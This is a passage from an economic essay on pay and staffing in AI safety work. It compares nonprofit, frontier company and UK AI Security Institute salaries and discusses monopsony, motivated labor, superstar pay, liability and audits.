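Even if the employers' answers were exactly right, salaries would not rise to match them. Competing employers bid up a software engineer's pay because she is worth about as much to one company as to another. Someone whose value comes from her knowledge of an unusual mission is worth much less to most other employers, so a charity only has to offer enough to make her prefer the job to her best alternative.

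Offering more can also be expensive when an employer has to treat its staff equally, which is the monopsony problem from the first section. Suppose an organization pays 20 people $150,000 each and can attract a 21st only for $200,000. If everyone must earn the same, the new hire costs her own salary plus 20 raises of $50,000:

$200,000 + 20 × $50,000 = $1,200,000 a year.

In the 2024 averages for filling an empty post, a senior hire was worth $1.45 million, which is more than this cost, and a junior hire was worth $272,222, which is less. An organization that leaves a post empty also saves the salary, so respondents may already have subtracted it from their answers. If they subtracted an ordinary salary of $150,000, the relevant cost is the remaining $1.05 million. The senior hire is still worth making if $1.45 million is the value of one year's work. If it is the value of three years' work,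 the extra cost over the same period is $3.15 million, and the hire is not worth making.

The same reasoning gives the largest raise worth offering. A raise of r costs this organization 21r a year, since the new hire and all 20 existing staff receive it. If the survey values are for one year, the organization should raise pay by at most $13,000 to fill an empty junior post and $69,000 to fill an empty senior one. To get its first choice instead of its second, it should offer at most $4,200 more for a junior post and $21,700 more for a senior one. These limits are far below the survey values, even though the leader in this example believes them all.

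The effect is weaker if the organization can pay staff different salaries. If only five colleagues do the same kind of job and need the same raise, the new hire costs $450,000 instead of $1.2 million.

Some leaders described this problem in 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community* (2017). One guessed that raising salaries by 50 percent might increase hiring by about 10 percent, and thought that the organization would probably want to raise everyone's pay. If the staff in the example grew from 20 to 22 at that price, the yearly wage bill would rise from $3 million to $4.95 million, or $975,000 for each extra person. The general formula for the cost of one more worker is

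w · (1 + 1/e),

where w is the current wage and e is the elasticity of supply. The leader's guess implies an elasticity of about 0.2, so another worker would cost six times the wage. An employer in that position could sensibly stop hiring while one more person was still worth several times her salary.

In *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market*, Jon Behar found that about a third of the replies to the 2017 question on attracting staff mentioned a fear of having to raise everyone's pay. Other leaders mentioned institutional limits on pay, worried about how high salaries would look to donors, or thought that qualified people did not exist at any salary.

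Of the $1.2 million, $1 million is a transfer from donors to existing staff, who do the same work as before. Society gives up only what the new hire would have produced elsewhere. Given its budget, an organization may therefore be right to turn down a hire that would be good for society, because it could spend that $1 million on other safety work.

### What workers give up for a mission

Pay can also stay low because people are willing to accept less, which economists call labor donation when the employer is a nonprofit. In *The Nonprofit Worker in a For-Profit World*, Preston (1989) compared white-collar workers in two national data sets. Managers and professionals in nonprofits earned about 18 percent less than similar workers in companies, and clerical and sales workers earned about 5 percent less. The surveys did not record whether an employer was a nonprofit, so Preston inferred it from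 the industry. She also warned that the gap might arise because less able workers choose nonprofits.

Later research with better data found a smaller gap or none. Hirsch, Macpherson and Preston (2017), in *Nonprofit Wages*, used US surveys from 1994 onward that did record the type of employer. Men in nonprofits earned less than men in companies with similar education and experience, but women did not. The economists then followed people who moved between a nonprofit and another employer within a year, which removes any fixed difference in ability between workers. Neither men nor women gained or lost much pay by moving, and the economists concluded that similar workers in similar jobs earn about the same in both sectors.

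That average includes many nurses, teachers and clergy, and it may not apply to safety researchers. Nonprofit hospitals sell much the same service as for-profit ones, while a charity that lowers the risk of extinction provides a public good. Public-interest law may be a closer comparison. Hirsch and colleagues cite a 1973 survey in which public-interest lawyers earned about 25 percent less than other lawyers with similar experience and education. DeVaro, Maxwell and Morita (2016) found that nonprofits in California paid lower wages than companies, and that the gap grew with skill. The nonprofits also offered more training and benefits, so wages alone overstate the difference in total compensation.

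Scientists may accept lower pay for the work itself, even in a company. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern studied biologists who had several job offers as they finished their postdocs. The best scientists tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom, which can hide how much pay they give up for that freedom, so Stern compared the offers each person received. Employers who let their scientists publish offered about 25 percent less. Some AI safety researchers may accept a similar discount for the freedom to publish, but Stern's result doesn't show how much they would give up to prevent a catastrophe.

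Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, explained why a worker who believes in a mission may need less incentive pay. In a simple version of their model, a project succeeds with probability a, which is also the worker's effort, and the effort costs her a²/2. If it succeeds, the employer gains π and pays her a bonus b, and she gets satisfaction worth θ. She chooses a = b + θ, so the employer's expected gain is

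(b + θ) · (π − b).

The best bonus for the employer is b = (π − θ)/2, as long as θ is no larger than π. If π is 0.6 and the worker doesn't care about the mission (θ = 0), the bonus is 0.3 and the project succeeds 30 percent of the time. If θ is 0.2 instead, the bonus falls to 0.2 but the chance of success rises to 40 percent. In the full model, competition also helps match workers with employers whose mission they share. This is a theory of bonuses and does not by itself predict a low basic salary.

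### Is lower pay a fair bargain?

When the engineer from the first section gives up $80,000 a year to take a safety job at $220,000, both she and her employer gain, so her lower pay doesn't indicate a market failure. But other people also benefit from her work without paying for it. Suppose her work is worth $760,000 to the public, but the funder can raise only $200,000 for the post. She won't accept less than $220,000, so nobody hires her, although the public would gain far more than the missing $20,000. Her willingness to take a pay cut makes this outcome less likely, since it lowers the salary a funder has to offer, but doesn't rule it out.

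A low wage can also depend on the field staying small. Daniel Jones (2015) argued in *The supply and demand of motivated labor* that nonprofits can pay less only while there are enough motivated workers to fill their jobs. Once they need more people, they must pay the market wage to attract workers who don't care about the mission. In US data, he found the largest pay gaps in places where nonprofits needed only a small share of the workforce.

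If 150 engineers would do safety work for $220,000 a year, funders could fill 100 posts for $22 million a year. To fill 1,000 posts, they might have to pay everyone $300,000, or $300 million a year. The cost per worker would rise by more than a third, so today's salaries are a poor guide to what a much larger field would cost.

Managers may also benefit from the workers' sacrifice. In the model in *Thanks for Nothing* (2009), nonprofits may exist because a surplus of motivated workers makes them attractive to managers, not because those workers prefer nonprofits. For-profit firms would drive nonprofits out if employers had to compete for motivated workers. If the model is right, low pay partly reflects the workers' weak bargaining position.

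Some evidence suggests that managers make sacrifices too. Temple University's *Do nonprofit CEOs donate labor* (2025) found that many nonprofits coped with higher minimum wages partly because their chief executives took pay cuts. The cuts were larger for executives whom the researchers expected to believe more strongly in the cause.

Salary data alone cannot show whether workers freely accept lower pay or monopsony holds it down. Vacancies help a little, because an employer should have no trouble filling posts at the lower wage if workers simply like the job. But the leaders surveyed in 2018 rated the shortage of suitable people at 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the shortage of money at 1.5. That fits monopsony, but it also fits the view that suitable people are too rare for any realistic salary to attract many more of them.

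### Low pay as a test of commitment

Some people in effective altruism defend moderate salaries as a way to select staff who share the organization's goals. A researcher often decides which questions to study, and an operations manager helps decide whom to hire. Employers can't check every such decision, so they want people with the same goals. Interviews may not reveal this, because applicants can learn what to say, but accepting a pay cut costs them money. One leader in the 2017 survey doubted that higher salaries would attract top talent, "since the most suitable candidates are also the most altruistic ones."

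Daniel Jones found some support for this view. Where nonprofit wages were furthest below for-profit wages, nonprofits did higher-quality work than for-profit firms. This is consistent with low pay selecting for motivated workers, but it does not show that raising pay would lower quality.

Behar thought willingness to work for less was a poor measure of both altruism and fitness for the job. Experienced people usually give up more money than beginners by accepting low pay, and are more likely to have children and mortgages. He also thought low pay might help explain why the movement had many young applicants for junior jobs but too few people with experience in management, government or AI.

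A simple rule shows how the test can go wrong. If m is the amount of pay a worker would give up for the mission and o is her best outside offer, she accepts a wage w when

w + m ≥ o.

Suppose a job pays $110,000. One engineer would give up $100,000 in salary to take it, but he has an offer of $300,000, so he turns it down. Another would give up only $10,000, but his best other offer is $115,000, so he accepts. The employer has hired the less committed engineer, and probably the less skilled one if outside offers reflect skill. Willingness to accept the salary is a good test of commitment only among people with similar outside offers and similar needs.

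A committed person may also have good reasons to refuse a low-paid job. She can take a better-paid one and donate part of her salary, which is known as earning to give. *Altruism and Occupational Choice* (Morduch and Szafarz, 2019) models the choice between donating labor and donating money, and finds that when workers' budgets are tight, what is best for them is not always best for the nonprofit.

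Employers can raise pay without matching the best outside offer. Behar suggested, for example, offering about $100,000 to a candidate who could earn $75,000 at another nonprofit or $150,000 at a company. She would still give up $50,000 a year, enough to discourage someone who cared only about money, but that is much less than most nonprofits ask people to sacrifice. He was less sure what to offer someone who could earn $1 million elsewhere.

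## Safety jobs inside frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models, pay safety researchers far more than most charities could. Two of the three largest advertise about the same pay for safety research as for capabilities research, which extends what models can do. These salaries are the strongest evidence against the claim that safety workers are underpaid.

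### Advertised pay

OpenAI offers base pay of $295,000 to $445,000 for two of its safety posts, *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* and *Researcher, Pretraining Safety*. It offers the same range for two capabilities posts, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning* and *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*. RL is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. RSI is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to do AI research.

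Pay varies across the other safety and capabilities posts. Among safety posts, OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* pays $380,000 to $500,000, and its *Researcher, Alignment Science* pays $250,000 to $445,000. Among capabilities posts, OpenAI's *RE/RS, Data Understanding* (2026) pays $445,000 to $555,000, and its *Researcher, Context* (2026) pays $250,000 to $380,000. The midpoints average $382,000 for the four safety ranges and $389,000 for the four capabilities ranges. Eight posts are a small sample, but they show no sign of a large gap.

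Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, also advertises similar pay for safety and capabilities work. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) lists a salary range of $174,000 to $253,000 for a job on a team that tries to reduce existential risk from AI. *Post-training Agentic Research Scientist, DeepMind* (2026) lists $174,000 to $252,000 for work on making the company's Gemini models more capable. Both jobs come with a target bonus of 15 percent.

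Pay is less even at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its safety jobs include *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, for experiments on keeping AI systems under control, and *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, for working out how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. *Research Engineer, Pre-training* is a capabilities job in the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic had raised the pay range for the Alignment Science job by March 2026 and for the other two by the middle of the year.

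| Anthropic team | Kind of work | January 2026 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Science | Safety | $315,000–$340,000 | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Interpretability | Safety | $315,000–$560,000 | $350,000–$850,000 |
| Pre-training | Capabilities | $340,000–$425,000 | $350,000–$850,000 |

The midpoint of the pay range for Alignment Science was 14 percent below that for pre-training in January and 29 percent below it by the middle of the year. The midpoint for Interpretability started above that for pre-training and ended level with it. In August, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, RL Engineering* (2025), a capabilities post, had a range of $500,000 to $850,000, so its minimum equaled the maximum for Alignment Science.

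Pay ranges this wide cover several levels of seniority, and Alignment Science may have been hiring fewer senior people. The midpoint of a range can also be far from what a typical new hire earns. Still, the figures rule out any general claim that Anthropic pays safety and capabilities staff the same.

Economists would expect similar pay if workers can move between the two fields. OpenAI does not require safety experience for its Agent Safety post, and an engineer who can train models for one team can usually do so for another. Such workers earn the market rate even in a field with far too few jobs, as explained in the first section.

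The high market rate also makes it hard for other employers to hire. In January 2026, Anthropic offered a base salary of £250,000 to £270,000 for alignment research in London, well above British government salaries.

### Equity

OpenAI's ranges cover only base pay. The company adds bonuses and equity, a share in its value, and equity can be the larger part of an employee's pay. *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the pay of most researchers at frontier companies at around $1 million a year. At that level, a researcher with a base salary of $370,000, the middle of OpenAI's most common range, would get more than 60 percent of her pay from equity and bonuses.

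The companies do not advertise the size of these equity grants. Suppose two researchers each earn a salary of $370,000, but one also receives $600,000 a year in equity and the other $300,000. The second researcher's total pay is $670,000, which is 31 percent less than the first's $970,000, even though their salaries are the same. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether safety and capabilities researchers earn the same in total.

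Equity is also harder to value than a salary. Google's parent company is publicly traded, so its employees can sell their shares once they own them. The commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, explains that the price of employees' equity in an unlisted company depends on the latest round of investment. They can sell only when an outside buyer makes an offer. If another company hires away the founders and leading researchers without buying the whole business, ordinary employees' options may become worthless. Employees who can sell may make large gains, and some donate part of them to safety organizations.

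### Superstar pay

A few researchers earn far more than $1 million. Epoch AI's rough estimates run from about $50,000 a year for a postdoc to more than $30 million for the best-paid researchers at frontier companies. Differences in ability need not be nearly as large as that. The economist Sherwin Rosen described a "superstar effect," which turns small differences in ability into large differences in pay under two conditions:

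- One person's work can reach a very large market.
- Several less able people cannot replace one who is slightly better.

Both apply to AI research. A better training method can improve a product with nearly a billion users. Companies also have limited computing power for experiments, so they cannot make up for poorly chosen experiments by running more. In an example from Epoch AI, a company can run ten large experiments. A very good researcher learns something useful from two of them and a superstar from three. Hiring a second very good researcher may not help, because both may learn the same things from the same two experiments.

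Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing. One researcher can cut that bill by 2 percent and another by 2.2 percent. The second is only a tenth better but saves the company an extra $20 million a year, so the company could pay that much more to hire her.

Competition pushes the offers higher still. If a company believes that winning the race to automate human work would be worth trillions of dollars, even a slightly better chance of winning justifies a huge salary. Epoch AI compares this with high-frequency traders, who spend large sums to trade a fraction of a second faster, with almost no benefit to society. Some capabilities researchers may therefore earn more than the social value of their work, so a safety researcher who earns less than they do is not necessarily underpaid.

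The size of the largest offers is uncertain. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered leading researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. 宁明亮Seerning notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Ben Mann of Anthropic both said the offers were real, while a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a bonus of that size. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the AI startup Thinking Machines Lab, a package that could have been worth up to $1.5 billion with the highest bonuses and a strong share price. According to 凤凰网科技's Chinese summary of the newspaper's reporting, *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), Tulloch refused, joined Meta months later on undisclosed terms, and announced his departure in September 2026.

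According to 新智元's *Anthropic开出2.7亿天价疯抢CS本科生！OpenAI迎史上最惨一周* (2026), the investor Jason Calacanis claimed on a podcast in November 2026 that a new computer science graduate had received an offer of $40 million in equity over four years. No public document confirms the offer.

None of the named recipients of these offers is a safety researcher. Most pay packages are private, so some safety researchers may also have received very large ones. But the superstar effect is a reason to expect fewer, because it depends on how much of a researcher's contribution the employer can turn into income, and lowering the risk of extinction earns the employer very little.

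### Why companies pay for safety

Much safety work earns money for the company. Customers will not let an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) handle their files or accounts if it often does something destructive. OpenAI's Agent Safety team turns real failures into training data that prevents similar ones, and works with other teams to build the improvements into OpenAI's products. The company also has to satisfy regulators and prevent misuse that would damage its reputation. OpenAI says reducing the most serious risks is "paramount" to its ability to keep deploying its models.

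In these cases a safety researcher resembles any other engineer who improves a product. Google DeepMind offered $262,000 to $365,000, plus a target bonus of 25 percent, for a senior researcher to develop safety training for Gemini and take it from research to production. Some of the work also makes models more capable. OpenAI's Pretraining Safety team, for example, aims to build "safer, more capable base models."

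Some safety research mainly benefits rivals and the public. For example, Anthropic's Alignment Science team does exploratory work on the risks of powerful future systems, and its members help write research papers. This work may improve the company's reputation and attract recruits who care about safety, but competitors can use the published methods for free.

The researcher from the first section reduces the risk of everyone dying by 1 in 100 million, which is worth $34 million to Americans. A company worth $1 trillion would lose all its value if everyone died, so the same reduction is worth $10,000 to the company, less than two weeks of her salary. If she also prevents product failures that would cost the company $2 million a year, it has a good reason to hire her, but almost entirely because of those savings rather than the lower risk of extinction.

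Many projects fall between these extremes. OpenAI wants its Alignment Science researchers both to publish results and to build successful techniques into its models. Company leaders may also pay for research that benefits everyone because they believe in it, as charity leaders do.

If a kind of safety work is worth little to a company, the company will hire few people to do it rather than pay them badly, because it has to pay the market rate.

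Safety work can also be worth more to the company than to the public. Suppose a safety team fixes a model's most obvious faults, which lets the company release a dangerous system a year earlier. The company would profit, but the public might be worse off. High pay for such work would not mean that the market values safety correctly.

### How many safety researchers there are

The theory therefore predicts too few safety jobs. Testing this requires counts of safety and capabilities researchers, which the companies do not publish. OpenAI's careers page listed 785 openings in June 2026, but these included jobs in sales and data center design, so safety's share of the total would be a poor measure of its share of research.

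Stephen McAleese made one of the more careful estimates of the AI safety workforce in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He listed organizations that work on AI safety, including teams inside companies, and estimated the full-time staff at each. He arrived at about 600 people in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The method misses people who do relevant research elsewhere, such as academics who do not call their work AI safety, and it depends on guesses about team sizes.

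The best-known estimate of the number of capabilities researchers is older and cruder. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, suggested that there were perhaps 100,000 capabilities researchers in the world and 300 alignment researchers. He cited attendance at a major machine-learning conference to support the larger number. But most attendees do not work on frontier models, and many do not try to make models more capable in any general way, so the ratio of about 300 to 1 exaggerates the imbalance inside frontier companies.

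Meta hired 778 research scientists in a single year, according to People in AI figures that 宁明亮Seerning cites. That is more than McAleese's count of technical safety researchers worldwide. Meta also lost 785, so its research staff did not grow, and not all of these scientists worked on frontier models. The comparison still suggests that safety is a small part of AI research.

Headcounts for individual safety teams are rare and go out of date quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that the number of people there focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. This was one person's estimate, and OpenAI has since advertised jobs on several safety teams.

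The field's small size doesn't by itself show that it should be larger. Doubling McAleese's figure of 600 technical researchers, at $1 million each, would cost $600 million a year. At $10 million per statistical life, the benefit to Americans alone would match that cost if the new researchers lowered the chance that everyone dies by about 1 in 5.7 million each year. Many people in the field would consider that a modest reduction. But if few other qualified people are available, much of the money would go toward raising existing researchers' pay, and the new researchers might be less productive.

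New researchers would also need computing power, which frontier companies ration among their teams. Headcount will become a less useful measure of safety work as AI systems do more of the research. The RSI team at OpenAI is building systems that can conduct research on their own. A company could then expand or shrink its safety work without hiring or dismissing anyone, by changing how much computing power it assigns to safety.

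### Why liability does not close the gap

In principle, courts could give companies a reason to pay for more safety. If a company had to compensate everyone it harmed, it would count their losses as its own costs. Steven Shavell, a scholar of law and economics, explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) why this fails when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose it spends x on precautions, and an accident that causes harm H happens with probability p(x). Society wants the lowest total of

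x + p(x) · H.

A company with assets A cannot pay more than A, so it chooses x to minimize

x + p(x) · min(H, A).

Imagine a company worth $1 trillion whose product could cause a disaster costing $20 trillion, somewhat more than Covid cost the United States. A safety program costing $500 million a year would lower the yearly chance of the disaster from 10 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000. That reduction is worth $2 billion a year to society, but it lowers the company's expected damages by only $100 million. The company will not pay for the program, even though its benefits to society are four times its cost.

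That example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell found that this rule can work better, because a company that meets the standard escapes liability. Suppose a court would treat the $500 million program as reasonable care. Without the program, the company faces expected damages of $1 billion a year (10 in 10,000 times $1 trillion). With it, the company owes no damages, so it saves $500 million after paying for the program. However, the court has to know what reasonable care is, and experts do not agree on how to make advanced AI safe.

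Liability does the least to deter the largest disasters. Nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone. A company that would be destroyed in a catastrophe would lose its assets with or without a lawsuit, so the threat of damages gives it no extra reason to prevent the catastrophe.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company had risked a much larger one. If an accident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $20 trillion in harm, the company could owe an extra $20 billion, which it could pay. This works only if a smaller accident happens first and a court can estimate how close that accident came to being a catastrophe.

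### Audits as a source of jobs

Rules can create safety jobs before an accident happens. A company that is legally required to have an audit will pay for one even if the audit does nothing for its products. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

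The federal government has sought a faster commitment. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Because these commitments are voluntary, they give auditors less certain business than the Illinois law does.

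If each of the six companies needed 20 people for its audit, that would create 120 jobs, a fifth as many as McAleese counted in technical safety research worldwide. But many of the people who can examine a frontier model already work in safety. Unless audit firms train newcomers or recruit from neighboring fields, they will compete with research teams for the same workers. This could raise wages, as federal research spending did for scientists in Goolsbee's study.

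The amount of useful work also depends on the audit rules. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer one that asks few questions, because it needs a satisfactory report. Even a demanding audit covers only what the standards require. It can create steady work in testing models and checking security, but it gives companies no direct reason to fund exploratory research that benefits their competitors.

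### Freedom to publish and object

Some people reply that company safety jobs look well paid only because the salary includes a compensating differential, extra pay that makes up for lost independence. In Scott Stern's study of biologists, employers who let scientists publish offered about 25 percent less. If the same applied to AI, a researcher who would accept $300,000 from an independent institute would want $400,000 from a company that kept her results secret.

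The restriction is only partial, since publishing is part of an alignment researcher's job at both Anthropic and OpenAI. But the company controls access to its models and can withhold commercially sensitive results. A researcher may be free to publish a new training technique but not to reveal that the company's next model failed a test.

Equity can make it costly for employees to object in public. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Even without such an agreement, an employee with a lot of equity loses money if her warning lowers the company's value, and one who resigns gives up her unvested shares.

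A researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 out of fear that it and its competitors were racing to build a technology they might be unable to control, according to 凤凰网科技. People with similar fears may demand a higher salary to join a frontier company, or refuse to join at any salary. Their reluctance would push up pay for company safety jobs without making the work more useful to the public.

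A safety researcher inside a frontier AI company can study models before their release and change how the company trains them, which she could not easily do at an independent institute. If she finds a fault that the company can fix cheaply, her discovery may quickly protect many users. But if she finds that a profitable model should not be released at all, the value of her work to the public depends on whether managers act on it or she can safely tell someone who will.

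## The UK AI Security Institute as employer and funder

A government can hire safety researchers directly, so their jobs do not depend on a company's profits. The British government does this through the UK AI Security Institute, a research organization in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its staff test leading AI models before and after release, tell officials in Britain and allied countries what they find, and study ways to make AI safer.

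The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. DSIT (2026) has set aside £240 million for it over the four years from April 2026, an average of £60 million a year. At £66 million, the institute costs each of Britain's 69 million residents about £1 a year. At $10 million per statistical life, the benefit to Britons alone would match that cost if the institute lowered the chance that everyone dies by about 1 in 8 million each year. British departments use a lower value, so by their standards the reduction would have to be larger.

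The money has mostly bought information and tools. The institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's report. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for testing models, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators use. But counts of tests and vulnerabilities don't measure how much the risk of a catastrophe has fallen.

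### Pay and the technical allowance

Most of the AI Security Institute's technical offers in 2026 fall between £65,000 and £145,000. Each combines a civil service base salary with a "technical talent allowance," which the employee can spend like any other pay. The government also contributes 28.97 percent of the base salary to the employee's pension, but nothing on the allowance. The table applies that rate to the latest pay bands, which come from the Institute's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*.

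| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total pay | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £40,850 | £24,150–£34,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,800 |
| 4 | £48,540 | £36,460–£46,460 | £85,000–£95,000 | £14,100 |
| 5 | £63,165 | £41,835–£51,835 | £105,000–£115,000 | £18,300 |
| 6 | £76,475 | £48,525–£58,525 | £125,000–£135,000 | £22,200 |
| 7 | £76,475 | £68,525 | £145,000 | £22,200 |

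The allowance at the top level used to exceed the base salary. An October 2025 advert, IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, offered a base of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230, for the same £145,000 total. Jobijoba listed the same figures in April 2025. Since October 2025, the base has risen by £7,705 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount, so a Level 7 researcher has gained only a pension contribution about £2,200 higher. Anthropic raised its American pay range for alignment researchers in the first half of 2026.

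The institute's top offer is 56 percent of the £260,000 midpoint of Anthropic's London pay range for alignment research, or 64 percent with the government's pension contribution included. This comparison uses only one company's range and leaves out equity and any pension contribution from Anthropic. The government's contribution is only a rough guide to the pension's value to an employee, because the civil service scheme promises a set income in retirement.

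The allowance exists because ordinary civil service pay is too low and too rigid for this labor market. Ellie O'Shea, a recruitment consultant, told The Stack that the civil service has "strict banding on salaries" and compares unfavorably with big corporations. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* for work on controlling AI agents says the institute places its technical jobs outside the standard pay framework for government digital staff because they require deep expertise in frontier AI.

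An allowance also avoids much of the monopsony problem, because only some staff receive it. Suppose 200 officials share a grade and ten of them are AI researchers. Raising pay for the whole grade by £68,525 would cost £13.7 million a year, while paying that sum only to the ten researchers would cost £685,250. The government also saves about £20,000 a year on each Level 7 researcher because it makes no pension contribution on the allowance.

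DSIT still has limited freedom to set pay. In a May 2026 letter published by Beyond the Vote (2026), its permanent secretary, Emran Mian, explained that departments make their own decisions on digital hiring and pay, but under central controls on headcount, pay and spending.

### Hiring outside the usual rules

Hiring speed was another obstacle. AI researchers are used to starting a new job about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission regulates civil service appointments, which normally require fair and open competition, but the law allows exceptions when the needs of the service justify them.

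The institute asked the commission for help in 2024, and the two tried out class approvals, which let the institute hire a small number of people without open competition as long as the type of role and the method of selection stay within agreed limits. Candidates still go through several technical and behavioral interviews. The commission monitors the appointments and publishes the more senior ones. By January 2026 it had increased the number of exceptions DSIT could use and extended the approach to other organizations.

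These jobs may lack the security that helps attract people to government work. The Civil Service Commission (2025) lists a research engineer and a technical engagement lead at the institute among the exceptions for April to September 2025, both on 24-month temporary appointments. A worker who accepts such a post gives up company pay without getting a permanent job in return. A short appointment also leaves little time to build a pension.

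### Recruitment and departures

Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge that the institute has succeeded in bringing top technical talent into government despite its lower salaries. Its small number of vacancies is consistent with that view. The institute's job board had eight listings in October 2026, at least four of which only invited expressions of interest, and its careers page showed no open technical roles in November. If low pay were leaving many posts unfilled, the institute would probably advertise more of them. However, it may advertise few posts because it cannot afford more staff, and a count of vacancies does not show whether the best candidates apply.

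The AI Security Institute may find it harder to keep staff than to recruit them. In 2026 it advertised a job working on pay and retention, with a salary of £44,620. The advertisement, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, describes these subjects as top priorities for the director and the chief technical officer, and the job includes developing "non-standard reward approaches."

Several of the institute's leaders have left. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who co-created it, departed in August 2024 (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, 2024). Adam Beaumont became interim director, replacing Oliver Ilott (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). By the end of November 2026 the institute had two new directors, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

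Two of the institute's best-known researchers gave reasons unrelated to pay for leaving their posts. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026) that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start a nonprofit for alignment research. Jade Leung stepped back as chief technology officer in September 2026 because of personal circumstances but stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

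These cases are weak evidence about the other technical staff. Some turnover is also built into the contracts. If everyone served 24 months and then left, the institute would have to replace half its staff each year even if nobody was unhappy with the pay.

### Access and influence

Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the government. His first reason for joining, in *Why I joined AISI*, was that coordination on AI is important and under-resourced. In his first few days, officials asked him to check the technical details of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies. Two years after giving his reasons for joining, he called the institute his favorite job so far. He also wrote that its results on Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, had received wide attention in the British and other governments.

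The institute also offers researchers computing power, models that the public cannot yet use, freedom from pressure to improve a product, and the chance to publish and work with outsiders. A 25 percent discount for the freedom to publish, as in Scott Stern's study of biologists, would reduce Anthropic's £260,000 to £195,000, which is still £50,000 more than the institute's top offer. The discount is probably smaller, since Anthropic's alignment researchers can publish too. Most of the gap must have other causes, such as belief in the mission, influence on policy, or some staff being unable to get an offer from Anthropic.

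The institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, so its access can be interrupted. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days. A longer interruption would have made the institute's work less valuable and weakened one of the main reasons to accept lower pay for it.

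### The case for matching company pay

The institute examines models built by people who earn several times as much as its own staff. It may miss more faults if its best testers leave for the companies that build those models. Matching the companies' salaries might mean raising average pay from £105,000, the middle of the institute's range, to £260,000. For 100 technical staff, that would cost £15.5 million a year, or 23 percent of the budget, before pensions and payroll taxes.

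The same £15.5 million could instead pay for more researchers. It would cover the salaries of about 148 people at £105,000, but they would also need computing power, managers and support staff. The institute spends about £660,000 in total for each technical employee, and at that rate the money would support only 23 more. Higher pay would then be the better use of the money if it made the existing 100 technical employees at least 23 percent more productive, by attracting better researchers or keeping them longer. The threshold is probably higher, because the £660,000 includes grants and other costs that would not rise with each new researcher.

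A selective raise would be much cheaper. Increasing the pay of ten senior researchers from £145,000 to £260,000 would cost £1.15 million a year, less than 2 percent of the budget. The institute can already do this through the allowance.

Other civil servants might reasonably object to pay parity. Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* describes a post whose holder oversees the institute, AI regulation and online safety, and leads 500 staff. A researcher on £260,000 would earn about 50 percent more than that official. Even now, a Level 7 researcher earns more than three times as much as the person the institute wants to hire to work on retention. An official who plans for floods or pandemics may also do work worth far more than her salary, but she has no offer from Anthropic. Pay parity would therefore reward researchers for their outside options, not for the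 larger gap between pay and social value. The government could reply that it needs the premium to fill the researcher's post but not hers.

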